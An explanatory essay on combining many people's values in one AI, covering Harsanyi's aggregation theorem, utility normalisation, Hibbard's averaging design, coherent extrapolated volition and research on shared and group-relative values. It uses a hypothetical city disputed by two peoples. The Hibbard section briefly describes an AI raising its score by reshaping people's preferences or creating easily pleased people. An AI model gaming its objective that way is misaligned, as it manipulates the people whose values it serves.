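# How averaging people's values for an AI can cancel or intensify group conflict

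## What it means to combine many people's values in one AI

AI alignment means making an AI system act reliably on the values of one or more people. When there are many people, someone has to decide how to combine their values. Economists call this problem preference aggregation, and they debated it long before it was applied to AI. One proposal for a very powerful AI is to give it the sum or average of everyone's values.

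In a hypothetical dispute, two equally large peoples, the Northerners and the Southerners, claim the same city. Both want to be safe and to have hospitals that work. Each also wants to govern the city alone, which they cannot both do. An AI acting for all of them can look after safety and health without opposing anyone, but it must also decide what to do about the city, even if it decides to leave things as they are.

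What the AI should do depends on its alignment target, meaning whatever its makers intend it to pursue once the technical work of aligning it has succeeded. If the target is "what the two peoples want", the makers also need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or one choice. Adding and averaging are aggregation rules that require preferences to be expressed as numbers.

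### Where the numbers come from

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. The numbers also represent the person's choices between gambles, which determine how far apart the numbers are. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a scale this way using bananas, strawberries and coconuts, and the same method works just as well for outcomes that affect a city.

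Suppose a Northerner's best outcome is that the North governs in peace, and her worst is a war that wrecks the city. We assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. To find her utility for shared rule, we compare it with a gamble between her best and worst outcomes. If she finds the two equally good when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of peaceful Northern rule, shared rule has a utility of 0.7 for her. If she finds Southern rule as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance, its utility is 0.4. The value of any more complicated gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

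This only works for someone whose preferences satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, which go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of C into both does not change that.
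- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse.

Real people violate these axioms. A Northerner who would not give up even the smallest chance of getting the city for any amount of money violates continuity, and people do talk about holy cities this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against requiring completeness, because people cannot always weigh their values against each other and can be perfectly rational without a single scale. Anyone who adds utilities assumes that this problem does not exist or hopes that it is small.

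Even if a person satisfies all four axioms, their preferences don't determine a unique set of numbers. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant and then adding a second constant to each gives new numbers that describe exactly the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This causes most of the problems discussed later.

### Harsanyi's theorem

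Why add at all? The usual answer is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955: Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued from premises that look almost too weak to object to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate them for an AI:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so a utility function Uᵢ represents person i.
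2. The AI's ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms, so the AI has a utility function U as well.
3. Whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the AI ranks it higher too.

It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights w are the same for every outcome x. The theorem also needs some pair of prospects on which everyone agrees, and the city meets this condition because both peoples prefer anything to war. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a slightly stronger unanimity premise, on which a prospect also ranks higher if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. With that premise, every weight can be positive, so nobody is left out of the sum.

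Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why these premises lead to addition with an example of two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann gives an apple utility *a*, and Bob gives a strawberry utility *s*. On the AI's scale, coconuts for both are worth 0 and bananas for both are worth 1. We want to find *x*, the value on this scale of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

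In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both tosses, each person has an even chance of getting the good fruit or a coconut, so neither cares which toss takes place, and the AI must rank the tosses equally. The expected utility of the first toss is half of x, the value of both people getting their good fruit. The expected utility of the second is half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Since the two must be equal, x is the sum of the two separate values.

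The last step introduces the weights. Let *w* be the value the AI assigns to Ann getting a banana while Bob gets his coconut, and let *v* be the matching value for Bob. An apple is as good for Ann as a chance *a* of a banana, so the AI must value her apple at *aw* when Bob gets his coconut. Then *x* = *aw* + *sv*. Harsanyi's general result does not require goods that come in separate portions, so it also covers a city that only one people can govern.

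The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this to warn designers that an AI which satisfies the axioms but does not maximise some weighted sum will, in some choices, pick an option that is worse for everyone. Even people who dislike adding therefore have a reason to accept it. A commenter replied, rightly I think, that the conclusion follows from the premises, so we should ask critics which premise they reject.

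One could reject the premise that the AI itself satisfies the axioms. Suppose Northern and Southern rule of the city have exactly the same summed utility. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin for the city than to give it directly to one side. An AI that satisfies the axioms cannot rank the toss above both awards, because the toss's expected utility is the average of two equal numbers. Another commenter made the same complaint using two agents, one that wants the universe full of paperclips and one that wants it full of staples. If each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight, an AI that leaves neither worse off than if they fought has to prefer a lottery to either certain outcome, which the axioms forbid.

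The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, a caveat that appears in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). This matters a good deal for two hostile peoples. If each is 90 percent sure that it would win a short battle, both may prefer the battle to sharing the city, even though at least one side is badly wrong. An AI that respected this shared preference would start the battle. The natural fix is to ask what people would prefer if they had the AI's better estimates, but that means departing from their actual preferences.

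### Why the weights stay open

If all the premises hold, the AI maximises a weighted sum whose weights are still unspecified. The table gives invented utilities for a typical member of each people, and the weighted sum under three choices of weights.

| Outcome | Northerner | Southerner | Sum, equal weights | Sum, Northerner × 1.5 | Sum, Northerner × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North governs | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | **2.1** |
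| Shared rule | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | **1.65** | 2.0 |
| South governs | 0.4 | 1 | **1.4** | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

War comes last in every column, and would under any positive weights, because both peoples rank it last. They disagree about who should rule the city, and that outcome depends on the weights. Equal weights give the city to the South, a modest tilt towards the North leads to shared rule, and a larger tilt gives it to the North.

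Whether two people's weights are equal depends on the scales used to measure their utility, so equal weights are not obviously fair. A Northerner whose scale runs from 0 to 2 has exactly the same preferences as one whose scale runs from 0 to 1, so "double weight" on one pair of scales is "equal weight" on another. No choice the Northerner makes, among gambles or anything else, could reveal which scale is right. Mononen summarizes the standard criticism in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which is that under expected utility, nobody can separate a person's weight from that person's utility.

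Harsanyi argued for equal weights by considering someone who chooses for society with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it. If risk-neutral, that person would maximise the average. This is a decent argument for impartiality, but it still requires the chooser to put a Northerner's loss and a Southerner's gain on one scale, which is the point in dispute.

Harsanyi thought that people could compare one person's utility with another's, if imperfectly. His dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. We make such comparisons constantly. Adding utilities only requires comparing differences, such as how much each friend would gain from the ticket. It does not matter whose life is better overall, because shifting one person's zero point changes the total for every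 option by the same amount.

Harsanyi answers sceptics by arguing that people's utility functions differ for reasons, among them genes, upbringing and experience, so in principle a single psychological law connects a person's situation and make-up to their utility. We know that law poorly, and he expects errors, especially when we judge people from a very different culture, but our judgements are still estimates of something. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as when an observer is left cold by the esoteric abstract art that a circle of devotees loves. When one people tries to judge a city's religious meaning to another, the case seems closer to the art than to the concert ticket.

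Giving up on comparisons also has a drawback. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule using only people's rankings of three or more alternatives can meet three modest demands at once: respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid having a dictator.

So designers tend to pick a common scale by convention, rescaling people's utility functions so that they can be added. This is called normalisation. The most familiar version sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and show which further axioms lead to this scale. One of them is anonymity, which makes the result independent of who holds which preferences. Other axioms determine whether "worst" and "best" range over the options now available or over everything possible.

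That last choice can determine whether someone lives or dies, as in a case Peitler and Schlag borrow. Four of five children would get 1,001 toys each under one plan and 1,000 under another, but the fifth child survives only under the second. If each child's scale runs only from the worse of these two plans to the better, an extra toy counts as much as a life, and the first plan wins four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which the other four children die, the extra toy counts for almost nothing.

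*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several well-known ways of adding expected utilities, each with its own axioms, differ only in the unit they implicitly use. A planner can therefore have several equally valid objectives. Someone still has to choose the unit, though mathematics can make that choice explicit.

### Hibbard's average

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, openly chose to average people's values. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first circulated in 2014, describes an AI that works in two stages. In the first, a system only observes people as they each talk with a separate assistant, and learns a model of the world that includes those people. In the second, another system chooses actions, evaluating each possible future by using the model of each person to rate it between 0 and 1 and then averaging the ratings. Parents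 or guardians answer for young children.

Much of Hibbard's design is meant to stop the AI from gaming its score. If the AI consulted people as they would be in the future, it could raise its score by altering them until they liked whatever they got. So it uses models of present people to rate the future world after a kind of simulated visit. Hibbard also counts only the people who exist when the AI evaluates its options, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Because this fixes the population, adding and averaging the ratings always lead to the same choice.

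He acknowledges that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's numbers. His reason for adding them anyway is political. An AI that cannot combine people's values can serve only one person's, and a powerful enough AI would make that person a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", since nobody can contribute more than 1 or less than 0.

The comparison is a little generous, because the limits cap a person's influence without making it equal. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 moves the average far less than someone who uses the whole range. With the ratings in the table, the average is 0.7 for Southern rule and 0.65 for sharing, so the South gets the city. If the Northerners rated Southern rule at 0 instead of 0.4, its average would fall to 0.5 and the AI would choose sharing. The ratings are also plain answers to a question and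 aren't tied to gambles, so Harsanyi's theorem does not directly support averaging them.

Hibbard moves away from the plain average a few pages later. He applies a curve to each rating so that gains count for more when they go to people with low ratings. This is a compromise with John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Hibbard's AI consults people much as they are. Ten years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) had instead proposed that an AI do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

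In his simplest illustration, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without getting him the diamond. The same reasoning might apply to a Northerner who wants to govern the city only because she believes Southern rulers would shut her people out of the hospitals. If that belief is false, a better-informed version of her might not mind who governs. The other conditions go beyond correcting false beliefs. If someone hates the Southerners but wishes she did not, that wish would count along with her hatred.

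Yudkowsky offered this as an "initial dynamic" rather than a constitution for the future. It was a first procedure meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want", and people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace it. He changed his mind about parts of the essay within days of writing it, and he remarked that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept it, but with a warning. According to a later reference article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead.

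Harsanyi's theorem concerns how to combine preferences, while most of CEV concerns which preferences to count. One could extrapolate people's preferences first and then add them up, as a commenter on the forum post assumed. But CEV would still need a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's wishes, because Yudkowsky wants strong wishes to count for more than weak ones.

Extrapolation might end the quarrel over the city if the quarrel rests on mistakes. But two peoples who knew all the facts, and had thought about them for as long as they liked, could each still want to govern. That leaves open what happens to their opposed wishes when an AI adds them up, and what a different rule would do with them. Another question is who will fight over the choice of rule if it can decide who gets the city.

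## Values people share and values that set groups against each other

Surveys and experiments suggest that two peoples who still want the same city after learning all the facts could have almost identical values. People in most countries put their values in much the same order and praise many of the same kinds of conduct, including loyalty to one's own side.

### How much people have in common

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared questionnaire answers from 63 nations. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values, including honesty, social justice and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for a value they opposed, to 7, for one of supreme importance. Schwartz and Bardi sorted 45 of these values into ten types and worked out how highly each sample rated each type.

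Researchers studied 13 samples that represented a country or region fairly well, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 people in Finland. They also studied about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average. It covers helpfulness, honesty, loyalty and other ways of treating the people one is close to. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) came next, and power (dominance over people and resources) came last.

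An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations in its set. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns rise and fall together exactly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The main exceptions came from Africa, where the mean was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi speculate that growing up in large, crowded households makes conformity more useful.

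Two groups whose values correlate at 0.9 can still disagree considerably about a particular value, because nearly everyone puts benevolence far above power, and that gap alone pushes the correlation up. The North American student samples had a mean correlation of 0.93 with the rest of the world's students. Yet students in the United States rated universalism, which includes concern for strangers, 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm, and it came seventh of the ten value types in their ranking.

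People may also claim values that they don't live by. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings on this questionnaire predict behaviour in many countries, including how people vote and whether they cooperate, and that a wish to look good did not explain the ratings in Finland and Israel. These findings make it unlikely that people only claim these values, but they don't show how people behave when acting on a value requires a sacrifice.

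Another way to measure agreement is to calculate how much two groups' answers overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, did this for 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes, using answers from 86,272 people. They compared groups that differed in gender, age, education, income, nation or religion. On average, two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90 percent.

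*People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, an article on this work for Science Trends, compares how much British and Polish people value security. About 86 percent of the answers overlap, although a chart of the two averages makes the Poles look much more concerned about security. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of equal width, the averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart. Knowing that someone is Polish would therefore tell you very little about how much she values security. This fits earlier research, summarised by Hanel, Maio and colleagues in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, in which people differed far more within countries than between them.

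Two peoples who share values may still want different outcomes. Suppose the Northerners and the Southerners give identical answers about security, but each people thinks it will be secure only if it holds the hills above the city. They are heading for a war over the hills even though their answers overlap 100 percent.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared values in anthropologists' descriptions of societies instead of questionnaires. On their theory, morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They therefore expected every society to approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs about the ethics and norms of 60 societies from all over the world.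 These contained 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows the thief isn't afraid of anyone.

This is good evidence that few societies, if any, despise cooperation, but weaker evidence that all of them approve of all seven behaviours. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies and of helping one's group in 44, but of dividing disputed goods in only nine. Some of the missing values were probably just not recorded, since societies with longer descriptions tended to show more of the seven. But the coders were also lenient, counting the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. In a 2024 follow-up, *Moral Universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry used software to search descriptions of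 another 196 societies for words associated with each value, and again found most of the seven in most places.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the 2019 article, pointed out that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead. Neither has much to do with cooperation, so a list of cooperative values leaves out much of what people care about. A larger problem for adding up values is that Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly it approved or what people did when two values clashed. They had the impression that societies differed in whether they put family or group first.

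### Loyalty to whom?

Coders in the 60-society study used a list of examples for each behaviour. The examples of helping one's group included siding with it in a dispute, giving its members preferential treatment and going to war to defend it. A paragraph praising any of these counted as evidence that people everywhere value cooperation. This is fair, because fighting for one's group requires cooperating with its other members. But if every society praises fighting for one's group, each has a moral reason to fight its neighbours when a dispute breaks out.

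"My people should prevail" is a group-relative value. People who hold it want the same thing, each for their own group. If h measures how far a group prevails, a loyal Northerner's utility is h(North) and a loyal Southerner's is h(South). Because they share h, both would agree on a questionnaire that loyalty matters. But an AI has to choose outcomes, and in the dispute over the city, the best outcome for one is the worst for the other.

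Whether group-relative values cause conflict depends on what the groups want and how much of it there is. Nearly all parents want their own children to be healthy. This normally causes no conflict, but it does when two families each have a sick child and there is only one dose of medicine.

Loyalty is very common. Curry and colleagues cite an older comparison of cultures in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of the 83 with data, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84. They also cite a survey in which people regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and as a moral duty in 38. One could reasonably call the duty to avenge relatives a widely shared value, but anyone who acts on it is likely to give another family a duty to take revenge in return.

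Benevolence, which ranked first internationally, also depends partly on who belongs to one's group. In Schwartz and Bardi's scheme, it concerns people one is close to, while universalism concerns everyone else. They explain the ranking by what groups need to survive. Families and small communities depend on their members helping each other, so they teach benevolence early and often. Concern for outsiders is useful when people must deal with strangers at school or work, but it "might even threaten in-group solidarity during times of intergroup conflict". If they are right, universalism may be weakest when two peoples are in conflict, which is when they most need it.

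For the same reason, the low ranking of power is less reassuring than it looks. Respondents said how much power mattered as a guide to their own lives. A man who doesn't want to order anyone about can still want his country to rule the city, and he may consider this loyalty.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people's moral judgements also depend on how an act relates to their own time, place and community. They read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, the Pacific and Indonesia, a Ukrainian village, and cities in California. In one story a man steals a stranger's money, and in another he bribes a witness so that an innocent person is punished. Participants rated how bad each act was, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not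 bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened in a distant society.

In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad when they were distant in time or space. The authority's approval had a clear effect in four. Fessler and colleagues had expected the effect of distance on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a wrongdoer brings risks and rewards mainly among the people one lives with, so people gain little from anger about distant events. The researchers expected an exception for wrongs done by a rival group, which people have good reason to condemn loudly.

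The participants said distant wrongs were less bad, not that they were acceptable. They also heard the three suppositions in the same order every time, so some may have changed their answers because the interviewer kept asking. Still, the result is a good example of a human universal that divides people. A Northerner and a Southerner could discount distant wrongs at the same rate, and each would take wrongs in the other's homeland less seriously.

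### Four ways to want a hospital

People talking about a group's "values" can easily confuse four kinds of preference. Suppose the city is planning its hospitals.

Northerners and Southerners both want children to survive infections. This is a shared value, meaning that nearly everyone wants it for everyone, or at least does not oppose it for others. The two peoples also have preferences that differ without conflicting. Each group would like nurses who speak its own language, and a city with enough nurses who speak each language can satisfy everybody.

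Some Northerners, however, want their hospital to be better than the Southern one, and some Southerners want the reverse. No amount of money for hospitals could satisfy both, because only one hospital can be better. These preferences are zero-sum, meaning that one group's can be satisfied only to the extent that the other's is frustrated. The wish to govern the city alone is also zero-sum.

Finally, a few Northerners want Southerners to go without treatment even when there are empty beds. They don't expect to gain anything from this, but they hate the Southerners and want them to suffer. A hostile preference is a preference, held for its own sake, that other people fare badly.

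Wanting to be ahead of a rival is easy to confuse with wanting the rival to do badly, since a person who wants to be ahead may be pleased when the rival falls behind. The invented figures below show how to tell them apart. Each of three plans has two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the quality of care Northerners would get and one for the quality Southerners would get. Three Northerners use these ratings to score the plans. The first wants good care for all, so she adds the two ratings. The second wants a Northern lead, so he subtracts the Southern rating from the Northern one. The third wants Southerners to do badly and counts only their rating, as a negative number.

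| Plan | Northern care | Southern care | Good care for all | Northern lead | Southern suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal hospitals | 8 | 8 | **16** | 0 | −8 |
| Cut both, the South more | 7 | 3 | 10 | **4** | **−3** |
| Favour the North | 9 | 5 | 14 | **4** | −5 |

The Northerner who wants a lead is indifferent between the second and third plans because both put his people four points ahead. The hostile Northerner prefers the second because it leaves Southerners with less, even though it also gives her own people worse care. So we can tell the two motives apart by offering a group the same lead in two ways, by raising its own position or by lowering its rival's.

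Real preferences usually mix several motives. A Northerner may want to govern the city partly for safety, partly for pride and partly out of spite, and he may not know how much each motive matters. Scarcity also makes harmless preferences conflict. If the city can afford only one surgeon, two peoples who wish each other good health will still compete for her time.

### How much people will give up to stay ahead

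The best-known evidence that people care about their group's lead over other groups comes from English schoolboys. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) told boys of about 14 or 15 that they had been grouped by whether they preferred Klee's paintings or Kandinsky's, but actually assigned them at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group, and the two groups had no history. Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He never awarded points to himself.

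Each boy had to choose from a fixed list of paired scores, one for a member of his own group and one for a member of the other group. One list ran from 19 points for his own group's member and 25 for the other's, through intermediate pairs such as 13 each, to 7 and 1. Choosing 19 and 25 would have earned the most points both for his own group and for the boys as a whole. Instead, the choices leaned towards the 7 and 1 end. The boys gave up points for their own group to reduce or reverse the other group's lead.

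This was startling because the groups meant so little. But the boys also tended towards fairness, and most did not simply choose the biggest gap. The list also doesn't separate the wish for a lead from hostility, because moving towards 7 and 1 both widens the lead and gives the other boy less.

Later experiments suggest that favouring one's own group is common but fairly weak among strangers. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled them in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* and found that people cooperated about 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. The difference was 0.19 when people only handed out money and 0.42 when the outcome depended on what everyone did. This favouritism came more from extra generosity towards insiders than from a wish to hurt outsiders.

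Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008) describes a game designed to distinguish these motives. Two groups of three people play. Each player has ten tokens and earns two units of money for each token she keeps. If she puts a token into one pool, each member of her group, including her, receives one unit. She ends up with one unit less than if she had kept the token, but her group as a whole gains one. If she puts the token into a second pool, her group receives the same amount, and each member of the other group loses one unit.

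Contributing to the second pool, which harms the other group, costs a player no more than contributing to the first and does her own group no more good in absolute terms. The only reason to choose it is to put the other group further behind, out of rivalry or malice. Players put almost everything they contributed into the harmless pool. When the members of each group could talk before playing, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harmful one.

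Here the players could help their own side at little cost and without hurting anyone. An older version of the game offers only the harmful pool, and people do contribute to it. An observer might conclude that they hate the other group, when many of them just want to help their own. It would be easy to make the same mistake about soldiers. A Northerner who volunteers to fight for the city shows that he will harm Southerners when that is how he can help his people, but he might much prefer to help them another way.

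Laboratory groups may be too artificial to bring out real hatred, so Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties in *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict between Natural Groups*. These participants were also reluctant to harm the other side, except when the opposition between the groups was moral. In another version, where they could help their own side with or without helping the other, greater enmity did affect their choices, because people were more willing to withhold help than to do harm. These results are encouraging for rivalries like those in football, but less so for an AI that serves peoples who each regard the other as wicked.

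### Why kindness and hostility might come together

Groups fight a lot, which is a little odd if most people would rather help their own side than hurt another. Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed an evolutionary explanation in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They simulated small groups in which each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists benefited their group at a loss to themselves, and hostile people missed out on the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups.

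Altruism and hostility were each a handicap on their own, because altruists lost out to selfish members of their group and hostile people lost the benefits of trade. But people with both traits were willing to fight for their group, and groups with many of them tended to win wars and spread into the losers' territory. The two traits could therefore spread together over thousands of generations. The simulated populations spent most of their time with either many hostile altruists and frequent war or many tolerant, selfish people and little war.

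Choi and Bowles's simulation shows what could have happened, but whether it did depends on how often our ancestors fought as groups, and anthropologists disagree about that. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. Lone killers committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes and similar causes. If ancient foragers lived in the same way, war may have been too rare to have the effect their simulation requires. But recent foragers live among states and farmers, so they may be a poor guide to the distant past.

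If the explanation is right, evolution gave people both kindness to neighbours and a readiness to fight strangers, which would be a problem for the idea of aligning an AI with the evolved values that everyone shares.

### When compromise is an insult

Experiments with small sums of money may also miss what people feel about holy places and homelands. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participant's side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some participants saw a version that added a material benefit, such as money. Others saw one in which the enemy also made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up its claim to something it held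 sacred.

Many participants regarded what was at stake as sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any material benefit. Adding money to the deal made these people angrier about it and more supportive of violence against it, while a symbolic concession from the enemy reduced both their anger and their support for violence. Money had the usual effect on people who did not regard the issue as sacred, making them less opposed to the deal.

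If an AI assumed that everyone has a price, gave the city to the South and tried to compensate the North with cash, it might provoke the war it was trying to avoid. A utility function can still represent people who would react this way. It can assign a lower utility to losing the city and then being offered money by the other side than to losing the city alone, even though the money would leave them richer. But the AI would have to describe outcomes in enough detail to include the insult. The participants were also reacting to hypothetical deals, and their answers may differ from what people accept after years of fighting.

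### Are political values really about allies?

Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) argue in *Strange Bedfellows* that people's political beliefs come from their alliances rather than from deep values such as equality or respect for authority. In their account, people first acquire allies, often those who resemble them, whom they depend on, or who share their friends and enemies. They then adopt whatever beliefs justify supporting those allies and opposing their rivals. They excuse their allies' wrongs, exaggerate their allies' grievances, and credit their allies' successes to merit. The theory is meant to explain why political camps hold strange combinations of opinions, and why someone who demands obedience to the police one year may cheer on people who fight them the next.

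If people choose principles that favor their own group, this would be a problem for an AI that collects people's values. A Southerner who says that the oldest inhabitants should rule the city, and a Northerner who says that the majority should, may each have picked the principle that gives their own side control. An AI that treated the two principles as basic values and weighed them against each other would be mistaking arguments made to win the city for moral beliefs. If a census later showed that the South had the majority, both sides might change their principles.

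Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a generous or a harsh welfare programme and told them which party backed it. Their party's support affected their opinions far more than the programme's content did, and liberals endorsed a harsh programme if they thought Democrats favoured it.

But people do not always follow their side blindly. John Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave people more information about policies and found that it affected their opinions at least as much as the party's position did. Perhaps people rely on their allies most when they know little. The theory also has to explain why people have the allies they do. If they choose friends who resemble them, they may be choosing partly for shared values, and then values would help explain their alliances.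 Schwartz and Bardi's observation that value ratings predict votes doesn't settle this, since people could choose a party to fit their values or adjust their values to fit their party.

People also often misjudge what others value. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (Hanel, 2018) reports four studies with 1,763 people in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. Participants underestimated how much their compatriots cared about the more important values and overestimated how much they cared about the less important ones. The errors were medium to large. If people misjudge their own compatriots this badly, they may well misjudge an enemy people too, although these studies did not test that. Some of the hostility between Northerners and Southerners could then come from mistaken beliefs about what the other side wants, the kind of mistake Yudkowsky's extrapolation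 is meant to remove.

### Do people have values at all?

Values may only be useful descriptions of what people do, although we have been treating them as things inside people that can be counted. A mountain range can be described as one mountain with three summits or as three mountains, depending on how much detail we want, and there may be no fact about which is right. Similarly, "she values loyalty" may sum up much of a woman's behaviour even if there is no stable object in her head that an AI could find and copy.

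Studies of behaviour give this view some support. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. Judging from this behaviour, how much the students valued helping strangers would have seemed very different depending on whether they were in a hurry. Personality measures generally predict what someone will do on a particular occasion only weakly, with correlations of up to about 0.3, but they are better at predicting a person's average behaviour over many occasions.

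Different ways of finding out what people value also give different answers, because a person's words, actions, feelings and private thoughts can conflict. Behaviour may even hide strong wishes. Someone who badly wants both to eat a cake and to lose weight may do nothing, and so look as if she cares about neither. Two peoples who keep an uneasy peace may likewise look indifferent to the city.

Group values make the problem worse because it is often unclear whose values they are. Schools, churches, parties and advertisers work hard to give people values. To belong to a group, someone may have to declare that she loves God or the nation above all else. Other members can easily check whether she says this, but it is much harder for them to check whether she acts on it. So a declared value can show membership while having little influence on what the person does. An AI that polled Northerners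 about the city might count many declarations of this kind, but one that looked only at what they did might miss the few who would die for the city.

Some wishes are about other people's wishes. A man may want a woman to love him, while she wants nobody to influence whom she loves. A Northerner may want Southerners to become loyal subjects of the North against their will. However well an AI understood each of these people, it would still need a principle for deciding whose wish gives way, such as "Act only on rules that you could want everyone to follow." The AI's makers have to supply this principle, because the AI can't discover which one is correct by observing any single person or derive it from mathematics.

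This argument weakens the hope that an AI could discover people's true values and add them up more than it weakens Hibbard's plan to average people's ratings. He can admit that ratings are only descriptions and still say that they are the best descriptions available. But then the time at which the AI collects them matters a great deal. If concern for strangers weakens during conflict, the same Northerners who would share the city after ten years of peace might, in the week after a massacre, rate every future by how badly the South does in it. The AI would count the same people equally both times, but could give the city to a different side depending on when it took the average.

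## When opposed values cancel in a sum

If two peoples want opposite things equally strongly, averaging their values can remove the rivalry from an AI's goals and leave only the goals the two peoples share.

Let s measure the things both peoples want, such as safety and working hospitals. Let z measure who governs the city, from −1 for Southern rule through 0 for shared rule to 1 for Northern rule. Everyone cares about this to the same degree, g, so a Northerner's utility is s + gz and a Southerner's is s − gz. If Northerners make up a share p of the people, the average is:

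p(s + gz) + (1 − p)(s − gz) = s + (2p − 1)gz

When the two peoples are equally large, p is 0.5, 2p − 1 is zero, and the average is simply s. An AI maximising it will build hospitals and prevent war, and the question of who governs won't affect its score at all. (Mutual hatred behaves differently, because an AI could satisfy both peoples' wish for the other to suffer.)

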